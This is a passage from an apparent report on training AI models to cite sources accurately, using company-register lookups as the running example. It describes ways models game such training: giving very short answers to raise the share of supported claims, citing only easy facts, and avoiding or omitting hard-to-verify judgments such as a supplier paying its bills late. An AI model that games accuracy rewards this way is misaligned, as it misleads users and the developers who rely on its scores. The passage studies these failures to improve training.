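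A model's internal activity might provide a further check. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model. Given one fabricated and one real citation, the classifier ranked the fabricated one as more suspect 89% of the time. This result comes from one small model and doesn't show that the model knew which citations were false.

### Claims that are hard to look up

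No register records whether Keller is a good director, whether a contract with Alder Bridge is fair, or whether the company will survive the year. Training based on register lookups can't reward good answers to these questions or penalise bad ones, and it may even teach the model to avoid such questions. A model asked whether Alder Bridge is a safe supplier could get full marks for giving Alder Bridge's company number, registered address and directors without mentioning that the company pays its bills late.

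Rewards for factual accuracy have a similar side effect. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a reward that measures what share of an answer's claims are supported by evidence. A model can score well on this measure by giving very short answers, so the reward also needs terms for detail and relevance.

Models also differ from people in which sentences they select for citation. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) found that models selected sentences containing numbers up to 22.6% less often than people did, and sentences containing personal names up to 20.1% less often. A claim from an official record often contains both a number and a name, as in "Maria Keller has been a director since March 2024". Training on human preferences narrowed the gap.

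DR Tulu addresses the same problem by using a second model to check whether each uncited claim needs a citation, and giving the claim no credit if it does. This makes it harder for a model to cite only the easy facts. But the second model can require a citation for a claim such as "Alder Bridge is a safe supplier" when no source for it exists. The developer then needs people who know the trade to grade the answer, and the assistant should present the claim as its own assessment, separate from the facts it took from the register.
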